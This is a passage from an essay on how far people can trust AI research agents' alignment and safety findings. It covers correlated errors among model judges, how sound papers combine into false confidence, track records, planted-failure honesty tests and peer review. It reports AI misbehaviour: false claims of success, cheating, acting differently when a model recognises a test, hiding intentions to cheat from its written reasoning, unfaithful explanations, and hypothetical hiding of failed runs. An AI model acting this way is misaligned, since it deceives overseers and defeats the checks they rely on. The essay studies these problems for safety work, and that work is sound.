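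Her confidence falls this far only because the tests are noisy. If each test were right 99% of the time, an honest model would normally pass all ten, and her confidence would be about 90% after either one pass or ten. But even with accurate tests, the flaw gives a dishonest model at least a 10% chance of passing everything, so no number of passes can multiply her odds by more than ten. More generally, if a shared flaw has probability *f*, unanimous reports can't multiply the odds by more than 1/*f*. To get from even odds to 99.9% confidence, she would have to know that the chance of such a flaw was at most about one in a thousand.

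### How often different models make the same mistake

Copies of one model that never exchange messages don't follow one another the way followers follow a guru. But Goldman points out that several sources may all reflect a third party, and copies of a model share their weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Running the model several times helps with errors that vary at random between runs, such as an occasional misreading of a log, but not with errors the model has learned, such as mistaking a test of politeness for a test of honesty, because every copy will make them.

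A developer could instead ask models from other companies, but those models have learned from much of the same text by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even across different companies and architectures.

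Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and even people who had never met would tend to choose them. But shared errors will mislead someone who treats agreement as evidence, whether they come from the models' training or from a question that invites a particular mistake.

One way to express the cost of shared errors is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

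effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between judges, *r*, is 0, every vote counts fully, and if it is 1, the whole panel is equivalent to one judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one.

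When the nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. A reader who assumed independence would therefore expect one unanimous verdict in 10,000 to be wrong, rather than about one in eleven. Changing the prompt, varying the randomness of the models' answers or having them reason step by step made little difference. Panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three datasets. This comparison probably favors the humans, because human opinion also defined the right answer, and some of the models' shared errors may have been defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

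Newer models make fewer errors, but their errors overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.4 independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues added three of Google's Gemini models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between the Gemini models. A second model from another company was therefore no more independent than a second model from the same company.

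They also tested ten judges, made by prompting each of five smaller models in two styles. The judges' errors were at least as correlated across prompt styles as within one style. Errors from two judges that differed only in training seed had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Combining strong and weak models did make the panel's judgments more independent. The correlation between a frontier model (one of the most capable available) and a small one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to the six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were also wrong much more often, which can outweigh the benefit of their making different mistakes. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 achieved on their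 own. On a dataset of safety-related preferences, where the frontier models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often than those three, 71.3% of the time against 68.0%.

Developers might be able to choose models that fail differently by measuring how they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a file-compression program to compare 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. These programs shrink files by finding repeated patterns, so if two models' answers compress much better together than separately, the models probably organise text in similar ways. Tieman and Markou then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, correcting for how tempting each wrong answer was. The corrected rate was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most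 alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. Similarity of meaning didn't predict shared errors in this way. Even the most dissimilar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, and Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a panel more accurate.

Most of these questions have short answers that someone can mark. Forecasting is closer to a safety judgement, because the forecaster has to weigh mixed evidence and give a probability. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1–0.3 in earlier work on human forecasters. The models are probably less alike than this figure suggests. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly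 correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common.

### How sound papers can add up to a false assessment

An error in a single paper often doesn't matter much, because someone can correct it later. Errors matter more when a developer combines hundreds of papers to decide whether to release a model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan to have each generation of agents help assess the next could therefore lead a developer to confidently release a dangerous model.

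Bowkis and colleagues start from the final estimate of the risk that a model is scheming. The estimate must be low and calibrated, meaning that models given a 1% risk are scheming about 1% of the time. To reach it, someone must interpret the alignment proxies and work out how the findings fit together. Bowkis and colleagues consider this synthesis another task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that agents trained on such judgement will make errors that reviewers miss, and that these errors may go unnoticed until after the model's release.

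The estimate can be wrong because one or more papers are mistaken, or because someone combined the papers incorrectly even though each is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of the second error. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume that agents' behavior is best understood through the persona selection model, which is roughly the idea that training selects a human-like character for the model to play. The risk would be low if the papers were independent, but it is much higher because they would all fail together if that assumption were false.

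The figures from the honesty tests show how large the difference could be. Suppose the developer initially puts the chance that the next agent is scheming at 20%, and each paper is four times as likely to be favourable if it isn't scheming. If the developer treats ten favourable papers as independent, the estimate falls to about one in four million. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and the papers would then have been favourable anyway, the estimate should be about 11%. The developer would be wrong by a factor of several hundred thousand, even if none of the ten papers contained a mistake.

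Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because the agents share weights, data and training. For example, agents trained against the same reward model will inherit its biases. The human reviewers also share biases, and the papers may share methods and concepts whoever wrote them. Some of these connections are easy to see, such as two papers using the same technique to look inside a model. Comparing papers in pairs may miss others. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a third records whether the results match. Any two of the three records are independent of each other, but any two determine the third.

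The dependencies can also change suddenly. Some papers might set aside the possibility of gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, because no current model can do it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the next agent could, all those papers would become unreliable at once.

### Would people discount the evidence anyway?

One objection is that nobody would treat AI-written papers as if careful humans had written them. People who know that some of the papers are bad, but not which ones, will give all of them less weight. A million papers from agents might then change their minds only as much as a few thousand from people would. On this view, unreliable AI research mainly wastes effort, and developers will end up believing roughly what they did before, without the false confidence that Bowkis and colleagues fear.

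Such caution would help, but it would have to apply to the whole body of research as well as to each paper. A very sceptical developer might let each favourable paper multiply its odds by only 1.1, but if it treated 200 such papers as independent, they would still multiply its odds by about 190 million. Discounting each paper slows the growth of confidence but doesn't limit it. To set a limit, the developer has to estimate the chance that all the papers are wrong together.

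Another objection is that some of the supposedly fuzzy work is easier to check than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers who test self-driving cars list the situations that matter, measure how many their tests have covered, and keep looking for ones they missed. Alignment researchers could do the same, and part of the safety judgement would then rest on measured coverage. But measuring coverage wouldn't show how strongly the results depend on one another, or whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

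Some people who hope to automate alignment research also want AI systems to develop a theory of how minds like their own work. People could then derive safety from the theory instead of adding up hundreds of test results. If that succeeded, most of the aggregation problem would disappear. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that evidence is easier to combine when there are fewer pieces, and that in the extreme case a single experiment might settle the matter. However, a theory would concentrate the risk in its assumptions, which Lean can't check.

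### Mapping and condensing the evidence

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. A Bayesian belief network is a diagram with a node for each claim, arrows showing which claims depend on which, and probabilities for each dependence. In the example of the ten papers, the persona selection model would have its own node, with an arrow to every paper. Anyone looking at the diagram could see that the papers shared a weak point.

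The diagram would also show where more research would be most useful. In the example, an eleventh favourable paper that made the same assumption would raise the estimated chance of scheming from about 11% to about 12%, because another favourable result makes the shared flaw look a little more likely. An experiment that reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1% would lower the estimate to about 2%.

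A map can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of. Before 2008, banks priced bundles of mortgages using models that included a correlation between defaults, but they had estimated it from years in which house prices had mostly risen. When prices fell across the country, far more borrowers defaulted together than the models had predicted. More careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped much, because the data contained little sign that this could happen. Someone had to question whether those years were a good guide, and agents trained to do well within an existing framework may have little reason to do that.

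The other proposal is to have an agent read all the papers and write a few new ones that capture what it learned, which Bowkis and colleagues call a compactification. To score these, a separate agent would try to predict the conclusions of the original papers from the new ones alone. Human reviewers would then have only a few papers to examine closely, and far fewer dependencies to worry about. This seems better than having an agent pick the most important existing papers, which would require the developer to trust its choice.

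But the score measures how faithfully the new papers represent the old ones. If ten papers rely on a false assumption, a faithful summary of them will rely on it too. At best, the assumption will be easier to notice in three papers than in three hundred. If the agents that write and score the summary are copies of one model, the first may leave the assumption unstated and the second may not penalize the omission, so the score could still be high.

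Developers could also test how well agents account for dependence between events before asking them for a safety judgement. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents sets of correlated events with known outcomes and checking the probabilities they assign. This would expose agents that habitually multiply probabilities as if the events were independent. Developers would learn less from it about dependencies that neither the agents nor the test's designers had recognised.

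### Shared errors among human scientists

Human experts aren't fully independent either. Engineers once hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested such programs in 1986, they failed together significantly more often than independence would predict. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes the shared failures partly to programmers reading an ambiguous specification in the same way and choosing similar designs. Les Hatton later showed that using several versions could still improve reliability without full independence.

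Scientists have more in common than those programmers did. They study the same textbooks, compete for the same grants and adopt whatever method is in fashion, and most nineteenth-century physicists shared a belief in the aether. Goldman nevertheless thinks a novice may often presume that scientists are partly independent, because they have reason to criticise one another's views. He contrasts this with the extreme view that scientists settle their beliefs purely by negotiation, without any influence from nature. If that were true, a scientist would be no more likely to accept a colleague's hypothesis when it was true than when it was false, and scientific consensus would not be evidence for the hypothesis.

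A field of human researchers usually has some members who learned a different method or would enjoy proving the leading laboratory wrong, but a thousand copies of one agent may have none. Developers can prompt some copies to be critical, but Kohli's and Hossain's results suggest that a new prompt does little to change which mistakes a model makes.

Adding a human to a panel of AIs may also bring less independence than it seems to, because the models learned from human writing. Spiro compared the subjects on which the three models tended to overestimate or underestimate with the pattern among human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87. With only five subject areas, this could easily be a coincidence, but it would be unsurprising if people and models often found the same false claims plausible.

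### What partial independence would take

Goldman describes two ways in which Y's agreement with X can add support for a claim. Y may reach the same conclusion independently, as when two scientists run separate experiments. Or Y may start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. In either case, if X had wrongly accepted the claim, Y might still have rejected it.

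Copies of one agent can reach the same conclusion by separate routes if they collect separate evidence. Suppose two copies train different small models on different data and measure deception with different benchmarks. Their scores come from the experiments rather than the agents' opinions, so agreement between these copies is stronger evidence than agreement between two copies that have read the same paper. But both copies may have misunderstood deception in the same way when they chose their benchmarks. A repeat of the same experiment, or a review of the paper by another copy, would depend on even more of the original design.

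Critical scrutiny is harder to get from a copy, because an objection that one copy missed probably won't occur to the next. It would help to give the second agent something the first didn't have, such as a tool for searching the training data for reworded test questions. For a proof claim, Lean's kernel is a far better check than ten more copies reading the proof, because it doesn't make the mistakes the copies share.

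Developers can measure partial independence directly when they have cases with known answers. Suppose agent X has endorsed 100 true findings and 100 false ones, and researchers ask agent Y about them all. If Y endorses 90 of each, it is a non-discriminating reflector, and its agreement should not change a reader's confidence. If Y endorses 90 of the true findings and only 30 of the false ones, its agreement should triple a reader's odds that a finding is true. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the errors that judges share. They warn against relying on the average correlation alone, because it can fall when a few judges develop a shared blind spot, even as the majority becomes less reliable.

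For measured claims, researchers could build such a set by planting bugs in the code of experiments they had already run correctly. For safety judgements, nobody has a supply of very capable models with known dispositions, so researchers could instead use smaller models with deliberate flaws and count how often Y caught a flaw that X missed. Someone would then have to judge how closely those flaws resembled the ones that might arise in the next model, and the agents and the people checking them might all make the same mistake in that judgement.

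## Credentials, track records and direct tests of the researcher

Agreement between researchers adds support only if they are competent, so a reader also needs evidence of each one's ability. A patient who can't judge an operation can find out where the surgeon qualified and how earlier patients fared. An AI research agent has benchmark scores instead of a degree, and perhaps a history of earlier findings. Researchers can also test it in ways a surgeon would not accept.

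### What a degree passes on

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement among experts. Before a university awards a doctorate in statistics, established statisticians check that the candidate has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. An employer who knows no statistics can then rely on their judgement.

That judgement is worth relying on only if the examiners are experts themselves. Goldman thinks the chain of examiners can begin with people who have proved their expertise in a way outsiders can check. If those people train others, an outsider may reasonably infer that the trainees have similar knowledge and methods. Some experts teach better than others or are stricter about whom they pass, so it also helps to know about the training programme.

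A chain of certificates can pass on errors too. Grundmann points out that phrenologists, who claimed to read people's characters from the shapes of their skulls, successfully taught their method to students who could apply it to new cases and teach it in turn. Credentials can also go out of date. Peter Duesberg was already a famous virologist when he began to deny that HIV causes AIDS.

### Benchmark scores as credentials

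Developers publish benchmark scores for much the same reason that applicants list their degrees, but Marchal and colleagues observe that benchmarks of factual accuracy mostly consist of narrow questions with answers from a fixed body of text. They would like the field to agree on a level of competence that an agent must reach in each domain before wide deployment, much like the standard for a medical licence. Experts would supervise the tests and try to make the agent fail. The researchers also want to test whether an agent can distinguish established facts from inference, opinion and speculation, which current models often confuse.

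Narrow questions are less of a problem when the candidate is human. Examiners can ask a student ten hard questions about regression and safely infer that she would notice if half the heights in a dataset were in inches and half in centimetres. The same inference is riskier with a model, which may make the alien mistakes that Bowkis and colleagues expect.

The model may also have seen the questions before. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 questions right, including all 60 that were in its training data. It got 30 of the other 40 right, so its score on new questions is 75%. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues tested for this effect by writing new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school-level problems. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, but the leading models did about as well on both. A reader who sees only the published score can't tell whether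 earlier exposure to the questions raised it.

The most important difference between a doctorate and a benchmark score is that a doctoral student spends years working near people who see what she does when an experiment fails just before a deadline. If she quietly drops the bad runs, her supervisor has some chance of noticing and will probably object. The degree is still only weak evidence of honesty, since Diederik Stapel had one and fabricated data. But a score on a set of statistics questions is no evidence of whether an agent reports its bad runs.

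An agent's training could be closer to an apprenticeship if developers trained it to imitate a particular researcher. Carlsmith imagines an AI that learns from so much of the work of Bob, a leading alignment researcher, that people could trust it to act as Bob would, even on problems where they can't judge its answers. Bob's reputation would then count in the AI's favor, much as a teacher's does for a student. Carlsmith says it is a very open question whether this would work. One difficulty is that Bob's published papers include little about the experiments he abandoned.

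### Goldman's eclipse

Credentials depend on someone having proved an expert right by other means. Goldman thinks a track record can provide that proof, and may be the best evidence a novice can get. At first sight, though, a novice seems unable to assess a track record, because she would already need to know the right answers to tell how often an expert has been right.

Goldman's solution is that a claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on the day will be able to look up and see. If someone repeatedly gets predictions of this kind right, an onlooker can conclude that she has some special knowledge or method, even if he doesn't know what it is.

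A researcher with a good track record might just have been lucky. Someone who guesses the answers to ten yes-or-no questions will get them all right about once in a thousand attempts, so a developer that runs a thousand agents that only guess will probably find one with a perfect record. Goldman points out that many expert questions have far more than two possible answers. A doctor has to choose from tens of thousands of medicines, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a sequence of steps that worked among indefinitely many that didn't. Even a few successes on questions like these are hard to explain by luck.

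A repair can also turn an esoteric claim into an exoteric one. A car owner may not know why her engine stalls, but she can tell whether it still stalls after the mechanic replaces a part. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts this but says maintenance is much harder to judge than repair. If the car owner's new brake pads work well, she knows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

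### Which alignment claims become checkable

Some alignment claims are much like the prediction of an eclipse, which takes an expert to make but which anyone can check. Finding a prompt that gets round a model's refusals may take an expert, but anyone can enter the prompt and see whether the model complies. A layperson can also check a claimed proof once someone has written a formal version and a proof assistant has accepted it, although a competent person still has to read the theorem.

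Measured claims often lead to predictions that others can check later. If an agent says that its training method will also work on a larger model, researchers will find out when they train one. The method may not work, as when a leading weak-to-strong method made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4. An agent could build a useful record by stating in advance how large an effect it expects and how confident it is. Researchers could then check whether roughly 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

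Developers can check other claims only after deployment. An agent might predict that a new model will seriously overstep its instructions in fewer than one in a thousand real tasks, and the developer can count the incidents once people are using it. By then the prediction has influenced the decision to release the model. If the prediction was slightly wrong, the developer can correct the model and trust the agent less. But as Carlsmith says, a flaw in the argument that a model won't behave catastrophically may leave no chance to try again.

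Alignment work also resembles maintenance more than repair. If a developer adopts a safety measure that an agent recommended and nothing goes wrong, perhaps nothing would have gone wrong anyway. Goldman notes that a novice can compare a treated system with untreated ones, but a developer can hardly release a dangerous model without the safety measure to make that comparison.

A record of safety judgements is also misleading because it covers only the models the agent passed. If the agent says that a model is unsafe and the developer therefore doesn't deploy it, nobody finds out whether the agent was right. Suppose the agent has passed 20 models and none has caused serious harm. Even if 10% of the models it passes are dangerous, and each dangerous one would have caused visible harm by now, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no harm from any of the 20. A dangerous model that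 was waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm wouldn't show up in the record either.

### Whose record is it?

A surgeon's results last year are usually a reasonable guide to her results this year, because people tend to change slowly. But an AI developer can replace a model's weights, change its hidden instructions or give it new tools without changing the product's name, so a track record under that name may describe a different system from the one now in use.

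A new model version or a different prompt can greatly change a model's behavior. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success on an impossible programming task about four times as often as GPT-5.4 had, so a reader who relied on the older model's record for honesty would have been badly misled. Telling Claude Opus 4.7 not to cheat reduced its attempts to cheat by nearly three quarters, with no change to its weights.

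Research groups raise a similar question. Clark points out in *How Can We Assess Whether to Trust Collectives of Scientists?* that a group's members change during a long project, and that its performance isn't just the sum of their abilities. A laboratory can still keep its reputation for decades, because the people who stay teach newcomers how to work. We can't assume that a new version of a model learns good habits from the old one in this way, although its developer may have trained both with similar data and methods.

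It is safest to attach a track record to the whole configuration, meaning the weights, the instructions, the tools and the program that runs the agent. Marchal and colleagues want systems that can trace a contribution to the specific agent instance that made it and to whoever authorised its work, which would make such records possible. But a record this specific will be short. A product might have 500 checked findings while its current configuration has only ten.

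The older findings still have some value if the new version is similar to the old one. Researchers can check this by giving the new version the problems on which the old one earned its record and comparing the answers, whereas a hospital can't ask a new surgeon to repeat her predecessor's operations. The test is fair only if the old problems and their solutions haven't entered the new version's training data.

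### Testing the researcher directly

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by trying to follow the physics, or by looking into the authors' reputations and how reviewers checked the book. Most real evaluation mixes the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because he doubts that this suspect could invent such a story. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence if the suspect could easily invent it.

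Researchers can examine how an AI reaches a conclusion far more closely than they can with a person. They can run the AI many times from the same starting point, whereas a human expert who is asked again remembers her first answer. Suppose an agent reads a set of test results and concludes that a model is safe. If it reaches this conclusion in 49 of 50 runs, the verdict at least reflects something stable in the agent. If it does so in only 31, a reader who saw a single confident report would have been relying largely on chance.

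Researchers can also test whether an agent reports its experiments honestly by deliberately causing a failure. For example, they could make the fourth of five training runs crash and check whether the agent still claims in its paper that the effect held in all five seeds. They could repeat this 50 times with different experiments, and the agent would have no memory of earlier tests. An agent that misreported 5% of crashes would still pass all 50 tests about 8% of the time, so a perfect result would make frequent misreporting very unlikely but would not rule out occasional misreporting.

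Testing an AI on problems people can check can give some evidence about how it will do on problems they can't. In Carlsmith's example, people can mark an AI's answers to physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They train the AI on the first level and test it on the second. If what it learned carries over, they have some reason to expect that it will also carry over to the third. That reason is stronger the more the step from the second level to the third resembles the step from the first to the second.

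A complete log removes the need for some testimony. A log the agent can't edit will show every experiment, including the discarded ones. No university could keep such a record of a human scientist, and few scientists would agree to it.

Finally, researchers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An agent that intends to hide a failed run may write down the plan first. Marchal and colleagues also propose that agents explain on request which tools they used, how much weight they gave to conflicting evidence and under what conditions their conclusion would no longer hold. But a written explanation may be plausible without describing how the model actually reached its conclusion. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for new questions and justified their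 choices without mentioning the pattern.

### Computational reliabilism

None of these tests requires anyone to understand how the agent works, so someone who agrees with Koskinen that such systems are opaque may wonder whether the tests can justify belief. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argue that tests of this kind can justify belief, at least for computer simulations. They start from the fact that a simulation has too many steps for a person to inspect, so scientists could never believe a result if they had to check every step first.

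Durán and Formanek's alternative builds on process reliabilism, Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. One good cup might be luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. On Durán and Formanek's account, a researcher is justified in believing a result if her belief comes from a reliable computer simulation.

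Ordinary process reliabilism doesn't require anyone to show that a process is reliable, so a person with a good espresso machine can be justified in trusting it without knowing anything about it. Durán and Formanek think scientists also have to give reasons for trusting the methods they use to establish reliability. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated might start by placing households at random, and nobody should trust the result if the random number generator is faulty. The generator therefore needs its own evidence of reliability, and so does whatever test supplies that evidence. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where the chain ends.

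They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- verification, which checks that the program solves the intended mathematical model, together with validation, which checks how well that model represents the real world for its intended use
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models with different structures give the same result
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
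- expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source on its own

Their account suits the programs an agent writes. A reviewer can verify, for example, that a scoring program computes the geometric mean the paper describes. The agent itself is harder to verify, because there is no mathematical model of good research that its weights are supposed to implement. Researchers therefore have to rely mainly on validation, which requires something to compare the agent's conclusions with. They can compare a measured result with a rerun of the experiment, but to validate a safety judgement they would need to know how a very capable model behaves when it could do serious harm.

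Robustness analysis needs real differences between the models too. Durán and Formanek describe a comparison of two epidemic simulations, one of individual Italians and their contacts and the other of travel between populations. If such different models agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either. They add, following Michael Weisberg, that a model's structure has to change as well as its settings. Running the same agent with 20 different prompts would therefore be a poor substitute for using a different kind of system.

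### When the tests stop working

A research agent, unlike a simulation of an epidemic, might behave differently when it is being validated. Apollo Research found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but took little reassurance from this because the model so often suspected it was being tested.

Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in half of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. If it recognises no tests, its chance of behaving well in all 20 of them is about one in a million. If it recognises 90% of tests, it misbehaves in only 5% of them and has a 36% chance of passing all 20. Twenty good results would then be weak evidence of safety. Testers can try to hide planted failures among ordinary tasks, but they have to do it well enough to fool each new model.

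Written reasoning can also become harder to read. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI published extracts from the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 in which words such as "overshadow" and "illusions" appeared repeatedly where their ordinary meanings made no sense. A reader can't tell whether these words are meaningless or carry information the model uses.

Developers can't safely solve the problem by penalising reasoning that looks bad. When OpenAI penalised a model for revealing an intention to cheat, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning but still often cheated. Reasoning is better evidence when developers haven't penalised it in this way, so a reader needs to know how the model was trained to decide how much to trust a clean transcript.

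### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

If an agent passes every test and a researcher accepts that it is better than she is at some kind of question, she still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski argued for the pre-emption view, which holds that an authority's belief should replace the hearer's other reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. Jennifer Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers, whose word may be very strong evidence but still has to be weighed with everything else.

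The case for pre-emption is partly statistical. Suppose the agent is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions in some field and the researcher about 70%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34% of questions, and the agent will be right in about four out of five of those. If she always follows the agent, she will be right 90% of the time. If she follows her own judgement in half of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, she will be right only 80% of the time.

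Grundmann bases his defence of pre-emption on what a layman knows when he recognises an expert. If he knows that she has considered more of the evidence and reasons from it better, he also knows that his own reasoning would probably lead him away from the truth wherever it departed from hers. This knowledge defeats his reasons without showing that any of them is false. Grundmann thinks the expert needn't even be able to explain her reasoning. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found solutions to many difficult problems without proofs, and Grundmann says that less able mathematicians should have deferred to him. However, some of Ramanujan's claims about prime numbers were false, so his colleagues were right to keep looking for proofs.

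Lackey's main worry is that someone who sets aside all her own reasons has no way to notice when an authority is badly wrong. Suppose an agent reports that a new model is safe to deploy, but last week the researcher saw the model hide a failed test from a user. If the report replaces her own reasons, she must disregard what she saw. If she weighs the report alongside them, the incident can lower her confidence or persuade her to delay the release.

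A defender of pre-emption has a good answer to the simplest form of this example. Grundmann's argument applies only if the expert has considered more of the relevant evidence, and the agent may never have seen the log of the incident. The researcher should show it the log and ask again. If it then replies that a fault in the test caused the behaviour, the pre-emption view says she should accept its verdict, while Lackey would let her consider whether the explanation is good. But the agent might produce an equally convincing explanation if it were wrong, so weighing its reasons could protect her less than it seems to.

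Pre-emption is most plausible where people have already established the agent's superiority by checking its answers. If an agent has been right about 990 of 1,000 conjectures, its answer on the next similar one deserves more weight than a mathematician's hunch. Nobody has established comparable superiority in safety judgements, so the researcher should still weigh her own reasons alongside the agent's judgement. She should also allow for the difference in stakes. If the agent had reported a surprising danger, she could have delayed the release without deciding whether to believe it.

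### Does it take an expert to use these criteria?

Levy thinks Goldman's approach asks too much of novices. He accepts that credentials, track records and Goldman's other criteria distinguish good experts from bad ones, and that people use them all the time. But he argues that using them well enough to settle a serious dispute takes expertise that novices lack.

A novice who decides which of two specialists has the better track record can be compared to an epistemic trespasser, an expert in one field who passes judgement on a question in another. Philosophers distrust trespassers' judgements, even though trespassers are highly trained and used to weighing evidence. The novice is also judging something outside her competence, with less training. In a long-running dispute, both sides usually have credentials. Frederick Seitz, for example, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences,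 and he became an ally of the people whom Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway call "merchants of doubt". Such groups also set up their own institutions and prizes. When track records are disputed, each side accuses the other of fabricating successes or counting the wrong things.

Levy concludes that these criteria can extend trust but can't create it. Someone who already trusts the leading universities will trust their graduates, and someone who already trusts rival institutions will trust theirs. Both use credentials in the same way, so if one ends up with better beliefs, it is because she trusted better institutions to begin with.

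The objection applies readily to AI agents. A reader comparing two agents that scored 91% and 84% on an honesty benchmark has to know whether the benchmark measures honesty, whether its questions leaked into the training data, and whether the developer chose it because its own model did well. If she relies on the developer's assurances about this, she is only extending the trust she already had in the developer.

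Grundmann thinks laypeople know roughly how science selects its members through training, open competition and criticism. Laypeople may therefore presume that these members have at least minimal expertise until they learn that something has gone wrong, and can look for agreement among them. This helps with human scientists, though Levy could reply that the two sides don't share a trust in science. It helps less with AI agents, because no scientific community has selected them by these standards. A reader can still apply it to the humans who test the agents, as long as those humans are independent enough to criticise the developer.

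A better reply is that researchers can create exoteric evidence about an AI on demand. Levy concedes that novices can sometimes judge an expert's track record when it is plain to everyone, but he says that disputes with such plain evidence don't last, so track records are least available where people need them most. That is true of human experts, whose successes and failures don't happen on demand. With an AI agent, researchers can deliberately crash the fourth of five training runs, and if the agent then reports five successful runs, someone who knows nothing about machine learning can see that the report is false. Researchers can repeat the test in front of anyone who doubts it.

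This reply works only for failures that are visible once someone knows what to look for. Levy says he can tell when ChatGPT has broken down, even though he doesn't know how it works, because it produces obvious nonsense or nothing at all. But an invented score can't be told from a real one unless somebody has kept the log. It takes expertise to decide which failures to test for, and more to decide what a set of passed tests implies about a model's safety. The objection is therefore strongest against safety judgements, where even specialists don't agree on which tests matter.

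Levy would put less effort into advising novices and more into making the signs of trustworthiness match reliability. He notes that buyers once relied on knowing the seller, and that when towns grew too large for this, governments and trade associations vouched for goods in other ways. For AI agents, an independent tester could keep its test problems secret, hide planted failures among ordinary tasks and publish how many times each version misreported. A novice would have to trust the tester, but anyone with access to the same version could run similar tests and might expose a false count.

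## Peer review

Planted failures can show how an agent usually behaves, but a reader also wants to know whether a particular paper is sound. If a human wrote it, she would normally ask whether it has passed peer review. A journal or conference sends the paper to a few experts in the field, who comment on it and recommend whether to publish it.

### What a reviewer checks and what she assumes

A reviewer usually receives a PDF, sometimes with an appendix or code, and has a few hours to review it. Under the *2026 Reviewing Guidelines* (2026) of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, she judges whether the paper is technically sound, clear, significant and original, and whether the evidence supports its claims. For a theoretical paper, she should examine the core arguments but needn't verify every line. On the conference's 2021 review form, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues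 (2023) reproduce in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, a reviewer could call herself "fairly confident" in her assessment without having carefully checked the mathematics or other details.

Suppose the paper reports that an effect held in all five seeds. The reviewer can ask whether five seeds are enough, whether the comparison is fair and whether the conclusion follows. She can't tell from the PDF whether nine seeds were run and only five reported. She normally assumes that the data are genuine, that the code does what the paper describes, and that the authors haven't left out anything important. Even if they supply the code, she seldom has time to run it.

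Acceptance after peer review means that a few competent people, assuming the paper was an honest report, found it plausible, interesting and well enough argued. That assumption is reasonable for most human authors, who could lose their careers for inventing data. When an AI agent wrote the paper, honest reporting is one of the things readers most need someone to check.

### Two committees, the same papers

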